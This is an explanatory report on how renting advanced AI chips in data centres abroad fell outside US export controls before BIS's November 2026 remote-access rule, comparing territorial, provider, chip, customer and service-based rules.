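# Renting AI chips across borders: why cloud computing in allied countries can escape national export controls

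## Renting AI chips and licensing their export: the basic terms

Export controls require sellers to get a government licence before sending certain goods to certain countries or buyers. The United States applies them to the advanced chips that train and run AI models, and Chinese companies generally cannot buy the best ones. In 2025 the Chinese internet group Tencent nevertheless had access to some of these restricted chips, Nvidia's Blackwell B200s, according to Financial Times reporting that Benzinga summarised. The Japanese company Datasection owned the chips, kept them in a data centre near Osaka and rented out their computing power through a third party. No chips went to China, and the arrangement was legal under the rules at the time.

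Renting compute, also known as remote access, means using chips over a network while they stay in someone else's data centre. Most of this business has nothing to do with China. Renting became a problem for export control because the US rules developed around the shipment of goods, and nothing is shipped to the customer in a rental.

### Who owns what, and what the customer does

A rented AI system involves a building with power and cooling, the chips and servers inside it, and a service that lets outsiders use them. One company may own all of this, or three companies may each own a part. The British firm Nscale is a "neocloud", a newer kind of cloud provider that rents out mainly AI chips. In a financing announcement, Nscale (2026) said it owns and operates everything from energy and data centres to chips and software. Lenders also have a stake. According to the same announcement, five of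 them committed $790 million to Nscale's site at Narvik, in northern Norway.

There can also be several companies on the customer's side. At Narvik, Nscale owns the data centre and Microsoft will rent more than 30,000 of Nvidia's Rubin chips there from 2027. OpenAI, which had planned to be a direct customer, expects to get computing power at the site through Microsoft, according to ITPro's *Has another OpenAI Stargate project hit the rocks?* (2026). The Osaka arrangement also had an intermediary. The company that signs the lease may therefore not be the one whose model runs on the chips, and a regulator that asks the chip owner for a list of customers may learn only about the direct customer.

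For the user, working on rented chips is much like using a computer in the same building. Engineers log in from wherever they are, upload their training code and copy their data to storage near the chips. Software then divides the job among hundreds or thousands of processors, which process the data and adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. The system periodically saves a copy of the weights. When the run ends, the customer downloads the final weights as a file or leaves them on the rented machines and serves its own users from there.

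How much of this the provider handles depends on the service, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) distinguishes three types:

- Infrastructure as a service gives the customer machines, sometimes "bare metal" servers with almost nothing installed, on which it runs its own software.
- Platform as a service adds managed tools. The customer brings data and a model design and submits a training job, while the provider looks after the machines.
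- Software as a service is a finished application, such as a chatbot. The customer types requests and never touches the chips or the weights.

These distinctions matter legally because Congress has been deciding which services BIS, the Commerce Department bureau that licenses exports, should be able to control. The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS explicit authority over remote use of controlled items. The Senate text covers only infrastructure services. *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a paper from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), objects that a company could escape the control by training the same model on a managed platform. The objection is hard to answer, since the chips and the resulting weights would be identical. The House text, which passed in January 2026, appears to cover finished software as well, which could let BIS control who may use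 an American AI model, not only who may train one. IAPS recommends that the Senate add platforms and warns that a law covering finished software would need carefully drawn limits.

### Why distance matters little

Chips that train one model together exchange results constantly, so they need to sit close to one another. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, note that developers typically concentrate these chips in large data centres to reduce communication overhead. The customer can be far away, because it sends code and data at the start, checks on progress, and collects the result. A signal from Beijing to northern Norway and back takes a fraction of a second, which is negligible in a large training run that lasts weeks.

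The files are also practical to transfer. A model with one trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which a ten-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer in about 27 minutes. Training data can take longer, but the customer has to move it only once.

Running a finished model for the public is somewhat more sensitive to delay than training one. But a chatbot takes seconds to write an answer, so few users will notice if it starts slightly later. Work that must get a response within milliseconds, such as steering a machine, needs chips nearby.

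Builders can therefore put data centres where electricity is cheap. Nscale has secured power at Narvik for 3 to 4 US cents a unit, compared with a European average of 10, and the cold climate reduces cooling costs, according to Infobae's *Cómo un remoto pueblo del Ártico se transformó en epicentro mundial* (2026), which drew on reporting by TIME. A customer that the law shuts out of one country can likewise move its work to another with little technical difficulty, provided that someone there has chips to rent.

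### The US licensing system

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. Sensitive items appear on a control list, each under a classification number. The most relevant numbers here are 3A090, for advanced AI chips, and 4A090, for the computers and servers that contain them.

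The EAR cover all items in the United States, US-origin items wherever they are, and foreign-made items with enough US content, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026). Under the foreign direct product rule, they also cover some foreign products made with US technology, so an AI chip made in Taiwan can fall under US law.

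A licence requirement attaches to a particular event, and the EAR define three:

- An export, under BIS's *§ 734.13 Export*, is chiefly an "actual shipment or transmission out of the United States".
- A reexport is a shipment or transmission from one foreign country to another.
- An in-country transfer, under BIS's *§ 734.16 Transfer (in-country)*, is a change in an item's end use or end user within the same foreign country.

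An American firm that sends a server from California to Oslo is making an export. If the buyer sends it on to Dubai, that is a reexport, and if the buyer sells it to another company in Oslo, that is an in-country transfer. Latham & Watkins observe that the definition of "export" dates from a time when companies shipped physical goods and kept equipment on their own premises, before a customer in Brazil could instantly use data held in Germany.

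Whether an export needs a licence depends on which control applies. A destination-based control depends on the country to which the item goes. Under the October 2023 rules, sellers needed a licence to send the most capable chips to Saudi Arabia or the United Arab Emirates as well as to China. According to Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023), BIS reviewed applications with a presumption of approval for the Gulf states and a presumption of denial for China. An end-use control depends on the item's use or recipient and can apply in any country. A chip bound for Japan may therefore need a licence because of who will receive it, even if the destination alone doesn't require one.

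Both kinds of control rely on lists of countries. Country Group D:5 contains countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Macau is not in the group, so BIS adds it by name, while Hong Kong counts as part of China for these purposes. Here, a "restricted company" is one whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a D:5 country.

Since 17 November 2023, sellers have needed a licence to supply advanced AI chips to a restricted company anywhere in the world, including its foreign subsidiaries. Some exporters came to doubt this after BIS changed course on a later rule in 2025, but BIS confirmed in guidance of 31 May 2026 that the requirement still applied, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). A Chinese company therefore could not avoid the licence requirement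 by buying the chips through a subsidiary in Singapore. Until November 2026, however, restricted companies could still rent such chips and use them remotely in data centres outside the restricted countries, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips* reports that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, did so through a Singapore subsidiary that had access to 2,304 B200s in Norway.

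### Measuring a chip: total processing performance

BIS needs a measure of which chips are powerful enough to control, and it uses total processing performance (TPP). BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) contains the formula:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds a third, which is the basic step of neural-network arithmetic. The factor of 2 counts the multiplication and the addition separately, as manufacturers usually do in their datasheets. Bit length is the size of the numbers being multiplied. The formula includes it because chips work faster on shorter numbers, so a maker could otherwise make the same chip look stronger or weaker by choosing a different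 format. If a chip has several processing units, their values are added together, and if different bit lengths give different results, the highest one counts.

A chip falls under 3A090.a, the category for the most powerful processors, if its TPP is 4,800 or more. It could reach that figure with 600 trillion operations a second at 8 bits or 300 trillion at 16 bits. A chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 also falls under 3A090.a if it packs a lot of performance into a small area of silicon. BIS added this second test in 2023 so that buyers could not get around the first threshold by combining many smaller chips.

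Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip from 2022, shows how the calculation goes and where it can go wrong. For the SXM version, Nvidia lists 3,958 trillion operations a second at 8 bits. Multiplying by 8 gives 31,664, which is twice the correct answer. Nvidia's figure assumes "sparsity", a technique in which the chip skips some of the zeros in its data, and the BIS definition counts only dense calculation, without such skipping. University of Tübingen's *H100*, a reference page for a computing cluster, gives the correction, which is to halve the figure. The datasheet number already includes the factor of 2, so:

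TPP of one H100 = (3,958 ÷ 2) × 8 = 1,979 × 8 = 15,832

The 16-bit figures give the same result, because the H100 runs half as fast on numbers twice as long. One H100 therefore has about 3.3 times the TPP that brings a chip under 3A090.a.

TPP also adds up across chips, so a thousand H100s have an aggregate TPP of 15,832,000. Analysts often describe a mixed stock of chips in "H100-equivalents", the number of H100s with the same computing power. Both units measure capacity, not how many hours a customer used the chips or what for.

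### Why the United States controls the chips, and since when

The US government justifies the controls on military and intelligence grounds. The stated aim of BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) was to restrict China's ability to obtain technology for modernising its armed forces. BIS's November 2026 rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, is more specific about AI. It warns of models that could help develop weapons of mass destruction and advanced conventional weapons, or support cyber-espionage, cyberattacks and disinformation.

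Governments control chips partly because, as Sastry and colleagues argue, they can keep people away from physical hardware much more easily than from data, algorithms or trained models, which anyone can copy. Training is also the most compute-intensive part of developing a model. On this reasoning, the chip's location hardly matters, because a model that a Chinese company trains in Osaka would have the same capabilities if trained in Shenzhen. But the argument is about what such models could do, and the reports about Tencent and ByteDance do not show that either company used its rented chips for military work.

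BIS issued the first of the chip export controls on 7 October 2022 and broadened them a year later, with most of the changes taking effect on 17 November 2023, according to Mondaq's *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition Of Semiconductor Equipment* (2023). In January 2025 it published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required chip licences worldwide, but in May 2025 it announced that it would not enforce the rule. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) introduced case-by-case review in January 2026 for sales to China of some chips in the class of Nvidia's H200. The November 2026 rule, which took effect on the 19th, formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule and extended licensing to foreign data centres that supply large amounts of computing power to restricted companies.

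That latest rule hardly uses the term "artificial intelligence" because, under Executive Order 14434, US documents now use "Super Intelligence", or SI, instead. An "SI semiconductor" is an AI chip, and the new term doesn't refer to any particular level of intelligence in the models.

### What "US-only" can mean

People who call an export control a "US-only rule" may mean that it binds only activity in the United States or that it binds only US providers. The first, a territorial rule, would cover a data centre in Texas, whoever owned it, but not one in Norway, even if Microsoft ran it. Under the second, a nationality rule, Microsoft would have to turn away a restricted company in either place, but a British or Japanese competitor could take the business.

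The EAR can apply to a chip even when it is outside the United States and held by a foreign company. Datasection was a Japanese company with a data centre in Japan, and its link to the United States was the Nvidia chips it used. A rule limited to US territory or US providers would not have covered it.

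## What a national rule can reach: territory, company, chip, customer or service

A government that wants to control rented compute can base its rule on the data centre's location, the provider's nationality, the chips' origin, the customer's identity or the rental service itself. The choice determines who has to obey, and the same rental can fall under one kind of rule but not another.

International law gives states several grounds for regulating conduct. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) applies the main ones to data centres. Under the territorial principle, a state may regulate conduct within its borders and conduct abroad that has substantial effects within them, though lawyers often treat the second as a separate "effects" principle. Under the nationality principle, it may regulate its own citizens and companies wherever they are. The protective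 principle lets it act against some conduct abroad that threatens its security. These grounds overlap, so the host country, the provider's home country and the users' home country may all claim authority over one data centre.

### The place of the data centre

A host country can enforce a territorial rule with its ordinary powers. Its officials can enter a data centre, demand records and fine the owner. The rule can also cover every provider and every make of chip in the country. In November 2026, for example, Malaysia's trade minister said that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

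Customers can easily avoid a territorial rule by moving their work to another country. A US rule would still cover a lot of compute, since the market researcher Synergy Research Group put 54% of world capacity in the United States in 2025. But only Norway has territorial authority over computing done in Norway. The United States might claim authority there under the effects principle, by arguing that the resulting model could harm American security, but that claim would not get US inspectors into a Norwegian data center.

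### The nationality of the provider

The US government could enforce a rule on US providers even when their servers are abroad, because the companies have managers and assets in the United States. Providers are also well placed to apply such a rule. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) note that providers already hold billing information and basic technical data about how customers use their hardware, and can restrict a customer's access. The paper therefore focuses on the legal entity that owns and operates data centres rather than the buildings. A proposed US rule that would require American cloud providers to identify their foreign customers takes the same approach.

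A national rule leaves out foreign competitors. Heim and colleagues accept that several countries would need to adopt their scheme, because AI work could otherwise move to places with weaker oversight.

The size of the gap depends on who runs the world's data centres, which Richardson and colleagues tried to find out. Their dataset contains 775 existing and planned projects in 123 countries outside the United States, worth $360 billion in total. In 2024 the researchers asked the AI search tool Perplexity about each of 193 countries, ran further searches where it returned nothing clear, and reviewed all the data by hand. They counted a company as an operator if it ran the data centre or provided cloud services from it. Few projects disclose how many chips they have, so the researchers used investment value as a stand-in for computing power.

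US companies operated only 18% of the projects, but these made up 48% of the total value. Among projects with reported AI uses, they operated 27%, which made up 56% of the value. Across all projects, Chinese companies operated 5% by value and companies from the host country 11%. The researchers could not identify an operator for the remaining 36%.

From these figures they estimated how much of the world's compute the United States could claim authority over, through either territory or providers. They took the 54% that is in the United States and added the American-run share of the rest:

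0.54 + (0.46 × 0.48) = 0.76

The researchers stress that their result, 76%, is a rough estimate. It combines a share of capacity with a share of investment, and Synergy's figure comes from a count of hyperscale data centres, the largest kind. The calculation also treats all the value without a known operator as non-American. If US companies ran all of it, the result would be about 93%. However, missing data on Chinese data centres may make 76% too high. Data collection ended in the third quarter of 2024, so the study leaves out more recent neocloud projects.

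Even a correct figure would measure only potential legal claims. Richardson and colleagues distinguish between claiming jurisdiction over a data centre and controlling it, such as being able to obtain its data or stop a customer's work. Control depends on a government's enforcement power, the company's cooperation and existing international agreements. The researchers expect the United States would have to negotiate such claims with host countries, as it has done under the CLOUD Act, a US law on access to data that American companies store abroad.

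### The origin of the chip

Richardson and colleagues found US-designed processors in every AI project for which they had chip information. A US rule based on the chip can therefore reach many data centres that a rule on US providers would not cover. The legal tool for this is the foreign direct product rule. BIS developed one version for the Chinese company Huawei. In 2022, BIS extended the approach to other Chinese organisations, Russia and Belarus, according to Learn Export Compliance's *Understanding the Foreign Direct Product Rule*.

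Take an AI chip that engineers design in California, a factory makes in Taiwan and a French company installs in Norway. The chip has never been in the United States. BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* sets out the version of the rule for advanced computing, here as it stood in April 2026. It works in four steps:

1. The chip must be the "direct product" of certain technology or software that is subject to US regulations, such as the design files. Alternatively, it must come from a plant that is itself a direct product of US technology, or whose major equipment is. This chip can qualify on both counts, because its designer is American and advanced factories in Taiwan use American machines.
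2. The chip must be of a listed type. Classification under 3A090, the entry for advanced AI chips, is enough.
3. The supplier must know that the chip is going somewhere within the rule's scope. In the April 2026 text this was "any location worldwide", so Norway counts.
4. The chip is now "subject to the EAR", but this does not by itself mean that anyone needs a licence. Another part of the regulations has to require one for the particular destination, user or use. Before 19 November 2026, an ordinary sale to a European provider in Norway needed no licence. Since then, the supplier has needed one if it knows that the data centre will provide restricted companies with more than 12 million aggregate TPP, the power of about 758 H100s.

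The third step was less settled than it appears from the text. The same regulations include a model certificate for suppliers, and in August 2026 the copy on CustomsMobile was still worded more narrowly. It covered chips going to listed higher-risk countries, or to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent there. Under that wording, the rule would not have covered a Taiwanese-made chip on its way to a French company in Norway. The November 2026 rule appears to be based on the wider scope, since lawyers describe it as a control on data centres anywhere in the world.

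US law also still applies after delivery. BIS now treats a change from a permitted to a prohibited use as an in-country transfer that needs authorisation, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Whoever has the hardware must get that authorisation, even an operator that had no part in importing it. The French company may therefore need US permission to rent out chips it already owns and keeps in Norway.

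Other states dispute this kind of reach because it lacks the usual basis of an American provider or a rental in the United States. The European Community made a similar objection in 1982, when the US government applied its export controls to European companies supplying equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline. It argued that goods and technology have no nationality, so their American origin gave the United States no authority over companies in Europe.

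The United States can reply that the protective principle covers serious threats to its security. This argument is easier to defend when the customer designs weapons than when it trains an ordinary chatbot, but a threshold based on computing power does not distinguish between them. WilmerHale also questions whether Congress has authorized BIS to issue every part of the November 2026 rule. That question of US law would remain open even if other states accepted the rule.

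A foreign company can face conflicting duties. Complying with the EAR does not exempt it from other countries' laws, and some governments legally forbid companies to follow certain foreign rules.

A chip-based rule is enforceable abroad mainly because foreign providers want to keep buying new chips. A French provider with no office in the United States will still want Nvidia's next generation. The Vanguard USA reports that operators already serving restricted companies must obtain a licence within 90 days of the rule's effective date or face future export restrictions. The Commerce Department has also said it could respond to countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions or additions to the Entity List, its list of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive US goods. The United States would have less leverage if providers could buy comparable chips made without US technology.

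### The identity of the customer

A customer-based rule specifies which customers a supplier may not serve. It can also cover a company's subsidiaries, as BIS's rules on chip sales have done since 2023 by testing where a buyer or its ultimate parent is headquartered. The November 2026 rule applies the same test to remote access. It covers both direct access and access through an intermediary, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

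Rules aimed at the customer have a weaker legal basis. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore is neither American nor on US territory, so the United States has to rely on the effects or protective principle. It also has few ways to punish the customer directly. In practice these rules bind the supplier, which requires a second connection. That connection can be the supplier's location or nationality, as in the EU's sanctions on Russia, or the chip, as in US rules.

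Such a rule also depends on what the supplier knows about ownership. A shell company with a hidden Chinese owner may pass the checks. An independent company with many Chinese clients is not restricted, even if it does the same work on the same chips.

### The rental service itself

A government can also ban renting out compute, whatever the hardware. The Council of the European Union did this for Russia in *Council Decision (CFSP) 2025/2032* (2025), which bans certain services to the Russian government and to companies established in Russia. These include high-performance computing, which explicitly covers access to graphics processors, and AI services, meaning access to models or to platforms for training and running them. The ban has applied since 25 November 2025. The EU had considered banning cloud services to Russia in an earlier round of sanctions but left them out, according to Digital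 Watch's *Will the EU ban providing cloud services to Russia?*.

The European Commission's *Provision of Services* (2026), a set of official answers to companies' questions, explains what the ban covers. EU companies may not rent "bare metal" servers or virtual machines with graphics processors to Russian companies, sell them time on supercomputers, or give them access to hosted language models. The ban covers infrastructure, platforms and finished AI services, and therefore avoids the gap that IAPS found in the US Senate's bill. It applies regardless of the number of chips or where they were made, so a French provider with Chinese-made processors has to comply too.

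The EU relies on territory and nationality to bind suppliers. Its standard clause, as in *Council Regulation (EU) No 269/2014* (2014), covers activity in the EU, EU nationals and EU-incorporated companies anywhere, and other companies for any business they do at least partly in the EU. A French company therefore cannot avoid the rules by putting its servers in Norway. Using a subsidiary outside the EU is also risky, because the Commission warns that this could count as providing the service indirectly. But the clause does not stop a Singaporean provider with no business in the EU from serving Russian customers.

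The EU ban is also weaker than the US rule when the customer is a foreign subsidiary. According to the Commission, EU companies may in principle serve a Russian company's subsidiary outside Russia, unless the service would benefit the Russian parent. The US rule applies on the basis of ownership alone. A provider can look up a customer's owner in a company register, unless the owner is hiding, but it may struggle to find out who will benefit from a training run.

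Member states are responsible for enforcement and can authorise exceptions, for instance for humanitarian work or for Russians' contributions to international open-source projects. Hughes Hubbard's *European Union Adopts 19th Sanctions Package Against Russia* reports that the EU has imposed similar restrictions on AI and computing services to Belarus. The EU's ban does not apply to Chinese companies, but it shows that a group of US allies can prohibit the rental of AI chips under its own law, without relying on the chips' American origin.

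### One rental under five rules

Suppose a laboratory in Beijing owns a subsidiary in Singapore. The subsidiary rents 2,000 H100s from a French company, which keeps them in its data centre in Norway. The chips' combined TPP is 2,000 × 15,832, or about 31.7 million.

The table applies five hypothetical rules to this deal and then changes one fact at a time. The first four rules are American, and the last is an EU ban with the same wording as the one on Russia, but for companies established in China.

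| Rule | Original deal | Provider is American | Chip involves no US technology | Customer has no restricted parent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Territory: US data centres may not serve restricted companies | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Provider: US companies may not serve restricted companies anywhere | Not covered | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Chip: every rental of a chip subject to the EAR needs a licence | Covered | Covered | Not covered | Covered |
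| Customer: every rental to a restricted company needs a licence | Covered | Covered | Covered on paper | Not covered |
| Service: EU suppliers may not rent compute to companies established in China | Covered if the parent benefits | Not covered | Covered if the parent benefits | Not covered |

In the original deal, a rule on US territory or US providers does not cover the rental, because the data centre is in Norway and the provider is French. A rule on the chip or on the customer can cover it. Whether the EU ban applies would depend on what the subsidiary does with the chips. The ban applies if the subsidiary trains a model for the laboratory in Beijing, because the parent benefits, but it may not apply if the subsidiary runs a separate business in Singapore.

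If the provider were American, the provider rule would cover the deal but the EU ban no longer would, assuming the company does none of this business in the EU. Norway is not an EU member, so it would need its own rule.

Chips without US technology are harder to find than the column heading suggests. A processor designed in Britain would still fall under US law if a factory in Taiwan made it with American machines. If a chip had no link to US technology, the customer rule would formally cover the deal, but the United States could not threaten to cut off the supply.

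Whether the November 2026 rule applies depends on both the chip and the customer. The original deal is above the rule's threshold and has needed a licence since 19 November, subject to the 90 days for existing arrangements. Before then, BIS did not regard supplying computing capacity as an export, and the French company could generally rent out the chips without a licence. The deal would still need a licence if the provider were American, because the rule has no exception for data centres that US companies run. The rule would not cover the deal if the chips were outside US law.

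The rental would usually also fall outside the rule if the customer had no restricted parent. But WilmerHale notes that the rule can still apply if a supplier knows that a permitted customer will use the chips to train or provide models for a company in China or another D:5 country. An independent company in Singapore could therefore rent the 2,000 chips for its own work without a licence under this rule, but the French provider would need one if it knew that the company was training a model for the laboratory in Beijing.

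## Why renting chips abroad needed no US licence before November 2026

Until 19 November 2026, a data centre outside the restricted countries could generally rent advanced AI chips to a Chinese company without a US licence. This was because of how BIS interpreted export controls, not because Congress had voted to exempt these rentals. Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility* (2026) explains that the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the main statute behind the chip controls, lets the president control exports, reexports and in-country transfers of items. BIS had concluded in 2009 that selling computing time is none of these, and it did not withdraw that view when it began restricting AI chips in 2022.

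### The advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014

In October 2008 an unnamed company asked BIS about cloud computing and "grid" computing, which spreads a customer's job over loosely connected machines in different places. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2009) replied the following January with an advisory opinion, a letter that tells a company how the EAR apply to its business. BIS said that the service of providing computing capacity is not subject to the EAR because the provider is "not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user".

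On this reading, renting out an AI chip does not export it, because the chip stays in its rack. If the provider also sends controlled software or non-public technical instructions to the customer, that part of the deal can still be an export.

BIS also told the company that a provider need not ask about a customer's nationality, since the service is outside the regulations. It added that if a customer exports the data a computation produces, the provider is not the exporter, because the customer gets the main benefit. Nixon Peabody's *Export Controls Alert* (2011) observed that BIS had put the burden of compliance on the cloud's user, not its provider. This arrangement is awkward when the user is in Beijing, where US officials have little enforcement power.

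BIS was stricter about computers that had gone abroad under a licence exception barring nationals of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria from using them, in person or over a network. It said that the bar still applied if the owner used such a computer to provide a cloud service, except in clouds that pool many machines, where nobody can tell which one a customer is using. So BIS could restrict remote use by attaching conditions to the export of the hardware, even though it did not control the service itself. It later put similar conditions in chip licences for the Middle East.

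The 2011 opinion dealt with "deemed exports", in which someone inside the United States gives a foreign national access to controlled technology. A cloud provider's foreign IT staff may be able to see customers' stored data, some of it controlled. According to Latham & Watkins, BIS concluded that the provider did not need deemed-export licences for these staff because it was not the exporter of its customers' data. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Cloud Computing* (2013) noted that BIS was still the only one of the main US export agencies to have issued formal guidance on cloud computing.

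The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) covers a customer who used a finished program on the provider's server without downloading it. BIS again found no export of software. It saw "no basis for a license requirement" even for foreign government users of a restricted class of encryption software, as long as the program stayed on a server in the United States.

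That last case shows that the gap also existed within the United States. BIS looked at what reached the user, not at where the server was. Latham & Watkins write that after the chip controls of 2022, customers in countries such as China were generally still free to use advanced chips remotely, whether the chips were in the United States or abroad. A company in Virginia that could not ship H100s to Shanghai could still rent them in large numbers to a customer there.

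However, each opinion addressed only one company's question, and BIS warned in 2009 that different facts might lead to different obligations. None of the opinions concerned a customer that rents thousands of identical AI chips for months, which is much closer to having one's own computer than using the pooled services of 2008 was.

### A control on buying chips and a question about renting them

BIS knew about the problem soon after it introduced the chip controls. A company or group commenting on the October 2022 rules pointed out that Chinese users could run their work on rented computers in other countries, possibly including the United States. It asked BIS to clarify its intentions given the 2009 and 2011 opinions. In October 2023 BIS replied that it was "also concerned" and was still considering how to respond.

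In the rule it published with this reply, BIS treated buying and renting differently. It cited credible reports that Chinese companies were buying chips through foreign subsidiaries, and using and running data centres outside China. For purchases, it added a licence requirement to section 744.23 of the EAR, its end-use control for supercomputers and advanced chips. For rentals, it asked the public whether to adopt further rules, such as know-your-customer checks. Covington told clients in *US Expands October 7, 2022 Export Controls Restrictions on Advanced Computing* (2023) that the rule put no restrictions on infrastructure providers.

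Some of the responses opposed a control on rental. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, advised BIS not to restrict US companies' cloud services to Chinese customers. CSET's *Comment on Advanced Computing Chips Rule* gave as one reason that the new requirement already dealt with the case CSET considered most worrying, Chinese cloud companies' own data centres abroad. SIIA (2024), a US trade group for software companies, warned that broad controls would damage American providers' standing and add to foreign worries about depending on American technology. CSET's argument was reasonable for data centres with Chinese owners, but it did not apply to a Japanese or Malaysian owner with Chinese customers. Most of the large rentals that reporters uncovered in 2025 were of that second kind.

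The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) proposed requiring US cloud providers to check their foreign customers' identities. It would not have required providers to get a licence to serve them.

The 2023 requirement in section 744.23 covered restricted companies anywhere in the world, but only when someone exported, reexported or transferred a chip for them. It did not apply to the sale of a chip to a Malaysian company with Malaysian owners, and under the 2009 opinion the later rental was not an export.

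Section 744.23 also controlled items for supercomputers, which BIS defines as systems with at least 100 petaflops of computing power at 64-bit precision, or 200 at 32-bit, within 41,600 cubic feet. (A petaflop is a thousand trillion operations a second.) Suppliers needed a licence for items going into such a machine only if it was in Macau or a D:5 country. An identical machine in Johor, Malaysia, was outside this control even if every user was in China.

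### Support by US persons

A separate section of the EAR, 744.6, regulates people rather than goods. It applies to "US persons", meaning US citizens and permanent residents, companies organised under US law and anyone in the United States. In BIS's 2009 opinion, this was the main limit on cloud providers. A US person needed a licence to provide any service, even one outside the EAR, that they knew would directly assist missile programmes in certain countries, or chemical or biological weapons anywhere.

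"Knowledge" here includes being aware that something is highly probable. But the provider in 2009 had told BIS that it could not see which programs customers ran, and BIS did not require it to find out its customers' nationality. A provider in that position would rarely learn enough for the restriction to apply.

BIS has since widened these limits to cover military intelligence and many forms of "support", including facilitating a transaction. In 2022 it restricted US persons from helping Chinese chip factories, but it did not create an equivalent restriction for computing, as the commenter who raised the rental problem had also pointed out. An American engineer at a data centre in Malaysia could therefore help a Chinese customer train a commercial chatbot, but could not knowingly help it train a model for designing missiles. Section 744.6 did not apply to the data centre's owner and staff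 if they were all foreign and worked abroad.

### The May 2025 policy statement

In May 2025 BIS addressed AI training directly. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing* (2025), which it described as an update to its earlier opinions, lists three activities that could require a licence:

- supplying chips to a cloud provider that will use them to train AI models for a restricted company
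- making an in-country transfer of chips that a provider already has, so that they can be used for such training
- supporting such training as a US person.

Training models for Chinese customers required a licence only if the provider also had knowledge that the model would serve weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. Providers could not avoid the requirement by choosing not to look, since BIS forbids companies to "self-blind".

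A law firm's analysis published by Mondaq concluded that training a model for a Chinese company was a "red flag", which obliges a supplier to investigate before going ahead, but was not in itself a violation. If the supplier found an ordinary commercial project, it could proceed. BIS also threatened to put foreign companies on the Entity List for training models that "could support" military-intelligence or weapons uses, even if the companies had broken no rule. This threat probably worried providers more than the licence requirement did, because BIS would not have to prove what anyone knew.

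The statement did not restrict most commercial work. A Chinese company could rent chips to train a shopping assistant or a video recommendation system, as long as nobody involved knew of a military purpose. The statement also covered only training, which BIS defined as feeding a model large amounts of data while using algorithms to improve its performance. Running a finished model for millions of users was outside that definition, although the general controls on weapons and military intelligence still applied.

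The second activity on the list departed from the thinking of 2009. BIS applied the term "in-country transfer" to chips that a cloud provider already had, which implied that a transfer might occur without anyone moving a chip. But BIS referred to use by a "transferee" and did not explain whether that includes a customer who only logs in. BIS used the idea again in the November 2026 rule, but dropped the condition about weapons and military intelligence.

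### Buying or renting the same cluster in Malaysia

Suppose that in June 2026 a Chinese company wants to use 2,000 H100s in a data centre in Malaysia. The 2023 rules did not require a licence for chips just because they were going to Malaysia, so whether one is needed depends on who receives the chips and what they do with them.

In the first deal, the company's Malaysian subsidiary buys the chips. The seller needs a licence because the subsidiary's ultimate parent is in China. Some exporters doubted this because the AI Diffusion Rule had moved the requirement for the most powerful chips out of section 744.23 and into a new worldwide licence requirement in section 742.6. BIS then announced that it would not enforce the new requirements, and these exporters questioned whether the older one still applied.

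The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) answered on 31 May 2026 in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*. The licence requirement for restricted companies dated from November 2023, so the decision not to enforce the later rule did not affect it. The buyer also could not count on getting a licence, because in 2023 BIS had excluded restricted companies from the presumption of approval it gave to other applicants outside the D:5 countries and Macau.

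In the second deal, a Malaysian company with no restricted parent buys the same 2,000 chips and rents them to the Chinese company's subsidiary. The seller needs no licence for an ordinary sale to the Malaysian company. The chips stay in the Malaysian company's racks, and the subsidiary uses them over a network. BIS wrote its guidance about chips exported to or for restricted companies and did not mention remote customers. Under the 2009 opinion, the rental still counted as a service.

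The Chinese company can train the same model whether it buys or rents the chips. If it rents, it may lose access when the contract ends, but that hardly matters for a training run of a few months.

The legality of the rental was still open to some doubt. In parts of the guidance, BIS described the requirement as covering chips "for" a restricted company. If the Malaysian company ordered the cluster only after signing a long lease with one Chinese customer, a prosecutor could argue that the chips had been for that customer from the start. BIS could also argue that a new tenant was a new end user under the definition of an in-country transfer. And if the Malaysian company handed over the servers themselves, or sold them to the subsidiary when the lease ended, it would need a licence because that would be a transfer to a restricted company.

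However, BIS had asked in 2023 whether it should regulate cloud providers, which suggests that its new requirement did not already cover their Chinese customers. Practising lawyers continued to read the rules this way. In July 2026, Freshfields still advised that the EAR did not generally control remote access unless it involved the export of a controlled item. An ordinary rental was therefore very probably lawful, though there was more legal risk in renting out a cluster that the owner had bought for a single Chinese tenant.

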